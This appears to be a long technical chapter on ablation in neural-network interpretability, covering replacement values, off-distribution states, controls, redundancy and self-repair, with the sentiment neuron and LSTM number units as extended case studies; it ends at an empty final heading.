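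They tested this on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than single units. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average, and 18% as much as resampling. By this reasoning, spoofing caused most of the damage from the usual methods.

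The best constant can still cause some spoofing, since every possible value may pass false information to the later layers. It also has to be fitted again for each component and task. Because it is chosen to minimize the damage, the researcher should measure that damage on examples not used in the fitting.

These methods remove everything a unit carries, which may be more than the researcher wants. A unit might track both whether a subject is singular or plural and where it appears in the sentence. *Counterfactual ablation* replaces the unit's value with its value on a matched input that differs only in the factor of interest, such as the same sentence with "key" instead of "keys". The unit then keeps its information about position. Li and Janson found that replacing values with the best constant ranked components in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation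 of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the average and 0.59 for zero. But matched inputs are hard to construct for many tasks. For example, there is no obvious way to reverse the sentiment of a long review while leaving the rest unchanged.

### States the network never normally reaches

Fixing a unit at a value it often takes can still create an abnormal combination with the other units. Suppose units A and B are copies, both 0 for negative reviews and 1 for positive ones, and some later units turn on only when A and B differ. Those later units are off for every ordinary review. Fixing B at any constant makes it differ from A for at least half of the reviews, which turns some of the later units on. The output may then change because of the mismatch, even though A still carries all the information about sentiment.

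Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is a general problem when researchers copy single activations from one input to another. For example, the natural activations of two units, plotted against each other, might all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Every such mixture stays among the natural points only if they fill a box with sides parallel to the axes.

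Leaving the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it *pernicious* when it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a circuit of three units that outputs "class A" if any unit is on. Natural class A inputs turn on either the first or the second unit, but never the third. Adding the average difference between the two classes to an input from class B changes its activations from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the others, so its activation is 0.5, while the first two units stay off. The output changes to class A, as a researcher would predict, but through a unit that no natural input activates.

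Such an effect can also change the output only in contexts that were not tested. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural range.

Liu and Chen (2026) report in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that distance alone is a poor warning sign. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then replaced activations to make the models change an answer, such as from "is" to "are". They switched off a planted pathway to see whether a successful change had depended on it.

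Each warning sign received a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance from the nearest natural activation never scored above 0.62. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the successes that relied on hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the other successes.

Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited every later unit to its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

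In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their usual ranges. The share was about 30% in one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, where the search was barred from the directions most likely to be the real mechanism. These figures are somewhat reassuring about ordinary interventions, although the check can miss unusual combinations of unit values. The interventions were also designed to produce a particular answer, while an ablation usually looks for a loss of performance.

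### One unit or many

Testing units one at a time takes one run per unit, but it misses units that can replace each other's function. In *cumulative ablation*, researchers remove increasingly large sets of units and plot performance against the number removed. Morcos and colleagues did this in 10 random orders so that the curve would not depend on a single order.

Measuring accuracy as more and more units are ablated can reveal a fragility that ablating only a few would miss. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and silenced 10% to 30% of the units at random during training. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units passed the share silenced in training, and then their accuracy fell quickly.

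Removing units in ranked order is a more specific test than removing them at random. Removing the highest-scoring units first tests whether they matter, while removing the lowest-scoring ones first tests whether the network can do without them. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed the lowest-scoring attention heads first in four models that solve mathematics problems step by step. Accuracy stayed near its original level at first, then dropped sharply as more heads were removed. In the smaller of two DeepSeek models, it had halved by the time 40 of 336 heads were gone. Comparing two rankings would reveal little before such a drop, or long after it, when both models would be broken.

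### What to measure

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it can stay the same even when removing a unit greatly changes the network's computation. In the toy network where A and B both compute praise words minus complaint words, the output unit gives each a weight of 1. A review with three more praise words than complaint words therefore produces a sum of 6. Removing B halves the sum to 3, which is still far above the threshold of one half, so the classification doesn't change. Measuring the sum itself would detect the drop.

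Another choice is whether to compare the outputs after removal with the correct labels or, as Li and Janson do, with the intact network's outputs. Removing a unit that causes mistakes improves accuracy, so the unit looks harmful when the outputs are compared with the labels. Comparing them with the intact network's outputs shows only that the network was using the unit.

For a language model, the researcher also has to decide which tokens to score. Mishra measured how much removing each head worsened the prediction of the final answer. But the models had usually already written the answer in their reasoning, so they could predict it almost perfectly by copying, which left very little error to measure. In the smaller DeepSeek model, a single head received 97% of the total importance. When Mishra used these scores to choose which heads to remove, two models with 1.5 billion parameters were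 28 and 32 percentage points less accurate than when the same number of heads were chosen based on how well the models predicted their reasoning.

Lower prediction error can also come with lower accuracy. In a larger Qwen model, the answer-based scores led to slightly better prediction of the reasoning text but 20.5 points lower accuracy. That accuracy gap is uncertain, since it comes from three repetitions and its 95% interval runs from −7.4 to 38.4 points.

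### Controls

Removing any large set of units may do some damage, so to show that the chosen units are special, a researcher also removes the same number of random units from the same layer. The layer matters because some layers can be more sensitive to ablation than others. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied, for example, ablations did more harm in early layers.

In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) show why this control is needed. They trained small models on English and one of 15 other languages. To find units involved in English grammar, they compared activations on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and chose the 5% of units in each part of the model that responded most reliably to the grammatical one. They set these units to zero and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical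 sentence a higher probability. For comparison, they removed five random selections of units, each matching the original in number and drawn from the same parts of the model.

Removing the chosen units inside the attention and feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. Removing chosen units from the hidden states passed between layers also lowered accuracy, but removing random units lowered it almost exactly as much. Without the comparison with random units, that drop would have looked like evidence of grammar units.

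Results for hidden states were different in larger models. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a similar method on seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, covering 67 grammatical phenomena. Removing the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for a random 1%. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. When they replaced the units' values with averages instead of zeros, the damage was again greater than with random units.

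They also chose the units for each phenomenon using 500 sentence pairs and measured the damage on another 500, because the units that score best on one set of examples rank highly partly by chance. Choosing units separately on each half gave sets that overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, so the selection did not depend much on which sentences they used.

A few random selections may not be enough for comparison. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed the most important head from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and accuracy fell from 69% to 1%. Separately removing each of three random heads from early layers changed accuracy by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. Someone who had tested only the first two would have thought that random heads hardly matter. Mishra drew no conclusion from the test and recommends using 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers.

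Comparison with random units also can't show whether the replacement value caused the damage. When Sun and colleagues set the enormous activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model got much worse, while zeroing an equal number of activations of about median size did no harm. Only replacing the enormous activations with their averages showed that they carried almost no information about the text.

Another useful check is to test the model on an unrelated task. If removing a supposed sentiment unit also ruins the model's arithmetic, the unit may supply something that every task needs, like the constant unit in the example. "Sentiment" would then be a poor description of what the model lost.

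### The measurement floor

The effect of removing one unit from a large model can be too small to measure. Mishra tested this on the DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, which has 250,880 units in its feed-forward layers. Removing a single unit changed the model's prediction error on its reasoning by a median of 0.000024. The smallest change the experiment could reliably detect was about 0.0001, four times larger.

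This limit comes from rounding. The model ran in a 16-bit number format that can represent only 128 values between 1 and 2, so activations in that range move in steps of about 0.008. A tiny change in one activation can make later sums round differently, which shifts the output by an amount that has little to do with the unit's role. Mishra estimated the size of these shifts with a *sham perturbation*, a disturbance about as large as a rounding error. The name comes from sham operations in animal experiments, which repeat the surgery without removing any tissue. If an ablation changes the output no more than the sham does, its effect can't be distinguished from rounding. Running the model in a more precise format should lower this limit.

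Mishra also scored units on two separate halves of the data and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| Units removed together | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The effects of removing single units also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. Mishra compared the effect of removing each of 50 groups of 100 units with the sum of its members' separate effects. Removing the group made predictions worse in 90% of cases, but the sum was negative for all 50, which implied that predictions would improve. Mishra concludes that the effects of single units cancel out and that researchers should measure groups of at least about 100.

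The case for cancellation is weaker than the case for a measurement floor. Mishra's scores for single units came from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a unit instead of measuring it directly. These estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablations and failed a check that Mishra had set. If each estimate were slightly too low, adding 100 of them could produce a negative sum even without cancellation.

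The floor also describes only typical units. Removing the top-ranked 1% of units raised the prediction error by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. The scores could therefore identify a set of units that mattered, even though they could not reliably rank typical units.

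## When removal changes little: the sentiment neuron and spare copies

The best-known single-unit feature is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent language model with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model received no sentiment labels, and its only task was to predict the next byte of text (roughly one character).

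### One unit out of 4,096

To find out what the model had learned, they ran labelled film reviews through it and recorded every unit's activation at the end of each review. They then trained a linear probe to predict sentiment from these activations, with a penalty for relying on many units. One unit's contribution stood out. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, that unit's activations formed two clearly separated groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

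Sorting the reviews by whether this unit was above a threshold was 92.30% accurate, while a probe on all 4,096 units was 92.88% accurate. The small gap shows only that the other 4,095 units add little to what this unit provides, which would also be true if they held copies of the same information. Radford and colleagues took the gap as a sign that this unit represented almost all of the model's information about sentiment, but the other units could represent much of it too.

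Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by training probes without the neuron. They used the original model and four sets of reviews, including SST and MR, which contain short excerpts from film reviews, and CR, which contains product reviews.

| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
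| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

On IMDB, the probe lost half a percentage point without the neuron and was still slightly more accurate than the neuron alone. On the shorter texts, the neuron alone was about three points worse than all the units together. On SST, removing the neuron raised the probe's accuracy by 0.11 points, which is only about two sentences out of roughly 2,000.

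Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on random sets of 100 units, apparently using SST. Most of these probes beat the neuron, whose score was in the lower tail of the distribution. The neuron can't explain their success, because a random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including it. In another test on SST, they removed units starting with those weighted most heavily in the full probe. Accuracy fell to the neuron's level only when about 100 units were left.

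Comparing a hundred units with one favors the hundred, and the sentiment neuron was still an unusually good predictor for a single unit. When Donnelly and Roegiest trained a probe on each unit separately, a few came close to it, but many were poor predictors. When they retrained the language model from scratch, they again found a strong sentiment neuron, but its activations were high for the opposite sentiment.

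How much the neuron stands out depends partly on which activations the probe uses. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's activation over the whole text instead of taking the last value, the probe gave large weights to more units. The last values also depended too heavily on the most recent words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the accuracy of the probe on all units from 91.76% to 52.17%. With averaged activations, accuracy stayed close to 89%.

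### The overlap in bits

Converting the IMDB accuracies to mutual information gives a rough idea of how much the neuron shares with the other units. Suppose that half of the reviews are positive and that a probe makes errors equally often on both classes. If its error rate is e, its answers carry

I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits

about the sentiment.

| Units available to the probe | Error rate | Information |
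|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 7.72% | 0.608 bits |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 8.23% | 0.590 bits |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 8.54% | 0.579 bits |

If the neuron and the other units shared no information about sentiment, together they would carry at least 0.579 + 0.590 = 1.169 bits, which is more than the 1 bit that sentiment contains. They actually carry 0.608 bits. The difference, 0.561 bits, is the redundant information minus any synergy between the neuron and the other units. The redundant information is therefore between 0.561 bits and the neuron's total of 0.579, so at most 0.018 bits are unique to the neuron.

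This calculation is only an illustration, because it measures the information in the probes' yes-or-no answers, and the activations themselves may hold more. Still, it shows how a single unit like the sentiment neuron can carry nearly all the information a probe needs, even though removing it makes almost no difference to the probe.

### Retraining a probe without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest ran the language model with the neuron intact, then deleted the neuron's values from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe could give more weight to any unit with the same information. Their experiment therefore measures the information in the other units and doesn't test what the language model uses.

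The two kinds of removal can give opposite results. In the version of the toy film-review network where only A affects the output and B is an idle copy, a probe retrained without A loses no accuracy because it can use B. But setting A to zero in the network makes it classify every review as negative. The reverse happens with unit C, which computes the length of the review. A probe for length fails without C, but the network's classifications stay the same because its output gives C no weight.

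In a recurrent network, each unit's activation at one step feeds into the other units at the next, so by the end of a review the rest of the layer may carry sentiment information from the sentiment neuron. Deleting the neuron's final value doesn't remove that information. To test whether the other units compute sentiment independently, a researcher would have to hold the neuron at a constant value from the first character onwards and then train a probe on the others.

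### Removing sentiment from a running model

Radford and colleagues did intervene in the running model, but to steer it. They had it write reviews while they fixed the neuron at +1 or −1 at every step. The reviews written at +1 were favourable, while every review they sampled at −1 contained negative sentences, though some also contained positive ones. They suggested the positive sentences might reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

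Changing the neuron's value changed the text, which is evidence that the model uses the neuron. The evidence is informal because they printed a handful of samples and didn't count how often the sentiment matched the setting or try the same thing with other units. It also doesn't show that the model needs the neuron. Testing that would require holding the neuron at a neutral value and measuring how much worse the model predicts real reviews, which neither team did.

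A later study removed sentiment from running models more systematically, but it targeted a direction instead of a unit. A *direction* is a weighted combination of all the activations in a hidden state. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for the direction that best separated positive from negative text in GPT-2 and Pythia models. If h is the list of activations and d is a direction of length 1, the simplest way to remove the direction is to compute

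h′ = h − (h·d)d

For example, if two units have activations (5, 5) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the state's value along the direction is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose value along the direction is zero. Both activations have changed, but neither is zero, and any information perpendicular to the direction remains.

Tigges and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. Any change to the model could only lower accuracy from 100%, but removing random directions lowered it by less than 1%.

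This result shows that the model used the removed information. But the direction was spread over many units, so silencing one would have left most of it in place. Some single units in the feed-forward layers affected sentiment in narrow ways. One in GPT-2 was active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Tigges and colleagues describe such examples as anecdotal.

The model also stored sentiment in more than one place in the text. In short stories about characters who love or hate parties, information about each character's attitude was present both in the words themselves and at the comma that followed. Tigges and colleagues replaced activations with those from a story with the opposite attitudes, then measured how far the model's preference for the right ending fell:

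| Activations replaced | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| The phrase before the comma | −38% |
| The comma | −37% |
| Both | −75% |

The two separate effects add up to the joint effect, so in this test neither place made up for the loss of the other. But Tigges and colleagues held the model's attention fixed, because otherwise the model could have compensated by no longer attending to the altered commas.

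### Removing units in pairs

When two units can each do the same job, removing them together reveals it. Let c(i) be the damage from removing unit i, c(j) the damage from removing unit j, and c(i, j) the damage from removing both. The *interaction* is

J = c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j)

In the toy network where A and B both affect the output, removing either one alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it from 100% to 50%, so J is 50 points. If the output required both units, removing either one would lower accuracy by 50 points and removing the other as well would not lower it further, so J would be −50 points. When the effects simply add up, as with the phrase and the comma, J is zero.

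Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a network of 24 components to test whether such relationships can be found from the outside. The network had three redundant pairs, which kept working as long as one member remained, and three complementary pairs, which needed both. A learning algorithm received data on the effects of removing each component alone, removing 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and making eight substitutions. It then had to predict the effects of removals that were not in the data.

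Over 20 versions of the network, the algorithm predicted the correct sign of J for 58 of the 60 redundant pairs. When it ranked all pairs by how redundant they seemed, its average precision was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Ranking them by the sum of their single effects scored 0.011, no better than chance, since only 3 of the 276 pairs in each version are redundant. The algorithm got the sign right for only 18% of complementary pairs.

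Yet for a typical pair, adding the damage from each separate removal predicted the combined damage more accurately than the algorithm did, because most pairs in the network don't interact. A researcher who tested this additive rule on random pairs would find it very accurate and still miss every spare copy. Tomaszewski built the copies into the network, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in trained networks.

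Removing units in pairs had already shown similar effects in a trained network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing any one of four others had very little effect. When they removed units in pairs, the damage in some cases exceeded the sum of the separate effects. After losing both units 12 and 19, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had still recognised after losing either unit alone.

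Meyes and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that one unit still represents the necessary features after the other is removed. But accuracy can show the same pattern when the two units carry different information. Suppose the correct digit scores 3 points above its closest rival, and two units each contribute 2 of those points, one by detecting a loop and the other by detecting a curved stroke. Removing either unit reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both reduces it to −1, so the answer is wrong. Measuring the lead instead of accuracy would show losses of 2, 2 and 4. The joint loss is the sum of the separate losses, so there is no interaction between the units.

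Even testing all 8.4 million pairs of units in the sentiment neuron's layer might reveal little. Most random sets of 100 units predicted sentiment better than the neuron did, so the information is probably available from so many units that removing two would hardly reduce it.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can also have a small effect because later layers compensate for it. A component's *direct effect* is what its own output contributes to the final prediction when everything else is held fixed. Ablation measures the *total effect*, which includes how every later layer reacts. One would expect the total effect to be larger, because losing a component should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

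McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer often changed a language model's output less than the layer's direct effect would suggest. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. They named this response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

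The recovery of about 70% that Heimersheim and Nanda cite occurred in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. If a layer there contributed 10 points to the answer's score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. McGrath and colleagues note that more important components may be more likely to have this protection.

Some of the recovery came from late feed-forward layers rather than from backups. These layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, and they lower it less when earlier layers promote it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points to a token's score and a later layer subtracts 40% of whatever was added. The net contribution is 6 points, so removing the attention layer lowers the score by 6 points instead of 10. This happens even if no other part of the model holds a copy. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the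 response was of this kind.

A smaller study of GPT-2 had suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly turns off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues used a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that still work without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed, using text from the whole training distribution instead of one narrow task. The recovery was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding what was lost. They traced part of it to the final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the state by 20%, this step makes every remaining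 contribution 25% larger. They traced another part to a small number of feed-forward units.

The measured amount of compensation may also depend on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats an ablation as a dose whose size can differ depending on whether the same component is set to zero or to its dataset average. It also points to many known components that push against a model's own prediction. Because these are already active in the intact model, removing what they oppose can look like self-repair.

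To find true backups, a researcher can remove the main components first and then score the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2's 144 attention heads, using a task for which earlier research had identified three main heads and eight backups. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one from the intact model barely distinguished the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94. This method takes far fewer runs than testing all 10,296 pairs of heads, but the researcher has to know the main components already.

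Compensation can't explain the results for the sentiment neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest recorded the activations from an intact model. The other units had no loss to compensate for and already carried the information.

### Training after the removal

Further training lets a network make up for removed units in ways that the original network could not. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the feature maps from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, and continued training. After one pass through the training images, the network was within 1 percentage point of its original accuracy, measured as how often the right class was among its top five guesses. Even with about 80% of the layer's feature maps gone, it recovered to within 4 points. A network that recovers like this may have relied heavily on the removed units before it learned to do without them.

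Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used removal followed by training to study *semantic roles*, which describe who did what to whom, when and where. They trained four small language models on Wikipedia text and looked for feed-forward units whose activity distinguished between roles, choosing up to 20 per layer. They set the weights of one role's units to zero, trained the model to answer questions about sentences, and measured its F1 score on questions about that role. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a model that kept the units:

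| Role | 0.4 million parameters | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (who did it) | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

The largest model became much better at identifying agents after losing its agent units. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that these units came to interfere with the task as models grew, while the time units remained useful at every size.

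The numbers are too unreliable to support either conclusion. Each comes from a single training run. They are also consistent with a test set of 500 questions, of which 104 were about agents and 41 about times. The drops for time would then be one or two questions each, and the gain of 14.4 points would be 15 questions. The models in this test also performed very poorly before any removal. The largest had an overall F1 score of 5.4%, although a model of the same size reached 65.8% in the study's main experiment.

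A second set of experiments is more reliable. Griffiths and Musolesi froze the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models and trained only a small output layer to answer the questions. They then set the agent units to zero and retested the models without further training. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

| Model | Agent units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | −9.4 | +0.1 |
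| GPT-2, 355 million | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, 70 million | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia, 160 million | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia, 410 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Griffiths and Musolesi point out that removing units before training tests whether the model needs them to learn the task, while removing them afterwards tests whether it needs them to use what it has already learned. In the second test, the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models clearly depended on their agent units, and the larger ones hardly did. Removal did not become helpful in the larger models, since the 0.5-point gain in the largest Pythia model is well within the 1.5-point variation between seeds.

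## When removal does damage: number units and the test of specificity

Neither team that studied the sentiment neuron tested whether its language model still worked without that neuron. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues ran that kind of test on every unit of another recurrent language model and found two that the model needed to make verbs agree with distant subjects. These *number units* are the strongest early example of a feature in single units.

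### Two units out of 1,300

In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to match "boy", although "cars" is closer. The model had learned only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. It passes the test if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet" after "The boy near the cars". Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, along with easier sentences with no noun between subject and verb.

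They fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero in turn, without scoring the units first, and repeated the tests. On the hardest sentences, where the two nouns differ in number, only zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently brought accuracy close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. In the table, "little change" means a loss of less than 10 percentage points.

| Sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
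|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| The boy greets; the boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. A unit that merely helped with long sentences would matter in both cases.

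On a collection of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. Someone who tested only natural text would probably have missed the singular unit.

### From the subject to the verb

The inner workings of the two units fit this role. The model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in which every unit has a memory cell and three gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word. If C is the content of the cell and C̃ is a candidate for new content, then

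Cₜ = fₜ·Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ·tanh(Cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, and the input gate i sets how much new content enters. The output gate o sets how much of the cell's content reaches the unit's activation, h.

An idealised singular unit would process "The boy near the cars" as follows. At "boy", the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so the cell replaces its old content with the candidate value, say −0.9. At "near", "the" and "cars", the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell stays at −0.9 whatever candidate value "cars" produces. The output gate opens just before the verb, and the activation becomes tanh(−0.9), or −0.72. If the subject is "boys", the input gate stays shut and the cell holds 0.

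The measured gates of both units behaved much like this, with singular and plural swapped for unit 776. However, the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun sets the number.

The outgoing weights are also consistent with this. The singular unit's activation is negative for singular subjects, and its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so their product is positive and makes "greets" more likely. The plural unit has the same arrangement for plural verbs. The weights of two units picked arbitrarily for comparison did not separate singular from plural verbs in this way.

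The gates also explain why removing each unit harms performance on only one kind of subject. For a plural subject, the singular unit's activation is already near zero, so setting it to zero changes little.

A mutual information score would not have revealed this division of labour. Lakretz and colleagues found that either unit's cell alone reliably predicts the subject's number all the way to the verb, since a value near zero is as informative as a negative one. The two units therefore carry nearly the same information. The model still needs both, because its output layer sums weighted activations, and an activation of zero adds nothing in favour of either verb form.

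### The unit that controls the gates

The gates have to be set at the right moments, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a probe to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. This number tends to grow with a word's position in the sentence, so they chose examples in which the two were unrelated. The probe explained 85% of the variation in the number of open phrases and relied heavily on a small set of units. Removing that set harmed agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random sets of the same size did, although the difference was only marginally significant in one of the five tests.

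One of these units, 1150, had an unusually clear pattern. Its cell stayed active from the subject until the verb, even when another clause with its own verb came in between, and then its activity dropped abruptly. Its connections to the number units were among the most extreme in the network. The weights to their forget gates were 8 and 11 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and those to their input gates were 16 and 7 below it. So while unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number.

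### Number in the other units

Removing the number units did not hurt the model's performance on the easy sentences, so it must have another source of information about number. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on activations at the subject from all units except 776 and 988, then applied it to later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

The probe's score is 1 if it is always right, 0.5 if it is at chance and 0 if it always gives the opposite answer. It scored well for several words and then fell to 0 around the second noun. The remaining units still carried grammatical number at that point, but it was the number of the latest noun.

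Ten of these short-range units had outgoing weights much like those of the number units. Removing all ten harmed the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did. The two number units therefore hold the number of a subject that must be remembered past another noun, and grammatical number in general is not localised in them.

Even that claim goes further than the evidence, because the probe was trained at the subject. Its failure at the second noun shows only that the other units no longer use the same code. They might still encode the subject's number in a different format, and detecting it would require a new probe trained at the later word on every combination of nouns.

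### Twenty Italian models

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in Italian. They used an existing model of the same design and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. Removing a single unit never reduced any of these models to chance accuracy. In the existing model, removing the most important unit, 815, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

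They then ranked the units by the damage each had caused alone and removed the top one, then the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects, accuracy fell to chance after two removals on average, and after fewer than four in every model. They also tested gender, which Italian adjectives must match, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"). Average accuracy on gender was close to chance after three removals.

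In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit's gates behaved like those in the English model. Seven of these units used negative values for one grammatical number and positive values for the other, so each did alone what two units did in the English model.

As the researchers removed more units, however, accuracy for plural subjects fell below the chance level of 50%, because the models increasingly chose singular verbs by default. Chance accuracy therefore doesn't mean that all the information has gone. Units further down the ranking must also have been supporting the plural, so "two units" understates how many take part.

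The mechanism also led to a prediction about new sentences. In "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", a model has to store the number of "boys" until the outer verb, "know", while also storing the number of "father" until the inner verb, "watches". A model with so few long-range units should keep the first number and lose the second. The Italian model did score below chance on the inner verb. Italian speakers also made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance. No one could have predicted the model's failure from a mutual information score alone.

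### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call the pattern in the first table a single dissociation, in which damage to one part of a brain harms ability X and spares ability Y. This is weak evidence that the part serves X, because X may be harder and suffer first from any damage. In a *double dissociation*, damage to a second part also harms Y and spares X. Difficulty can't explain both results, since X and Y can't each be harder than the other. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955.

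Units 776 and 988 form a double dissociation between plural and singular subjects. The evidence for a double dissociation between distant and close agreement is only half complete. Removing the two number units harms distant agreement and spares close agreement, but Lakretz and colleagues tested the ten short-range units only on the easy sentences.

### A processor with a Donkey Kong transistor

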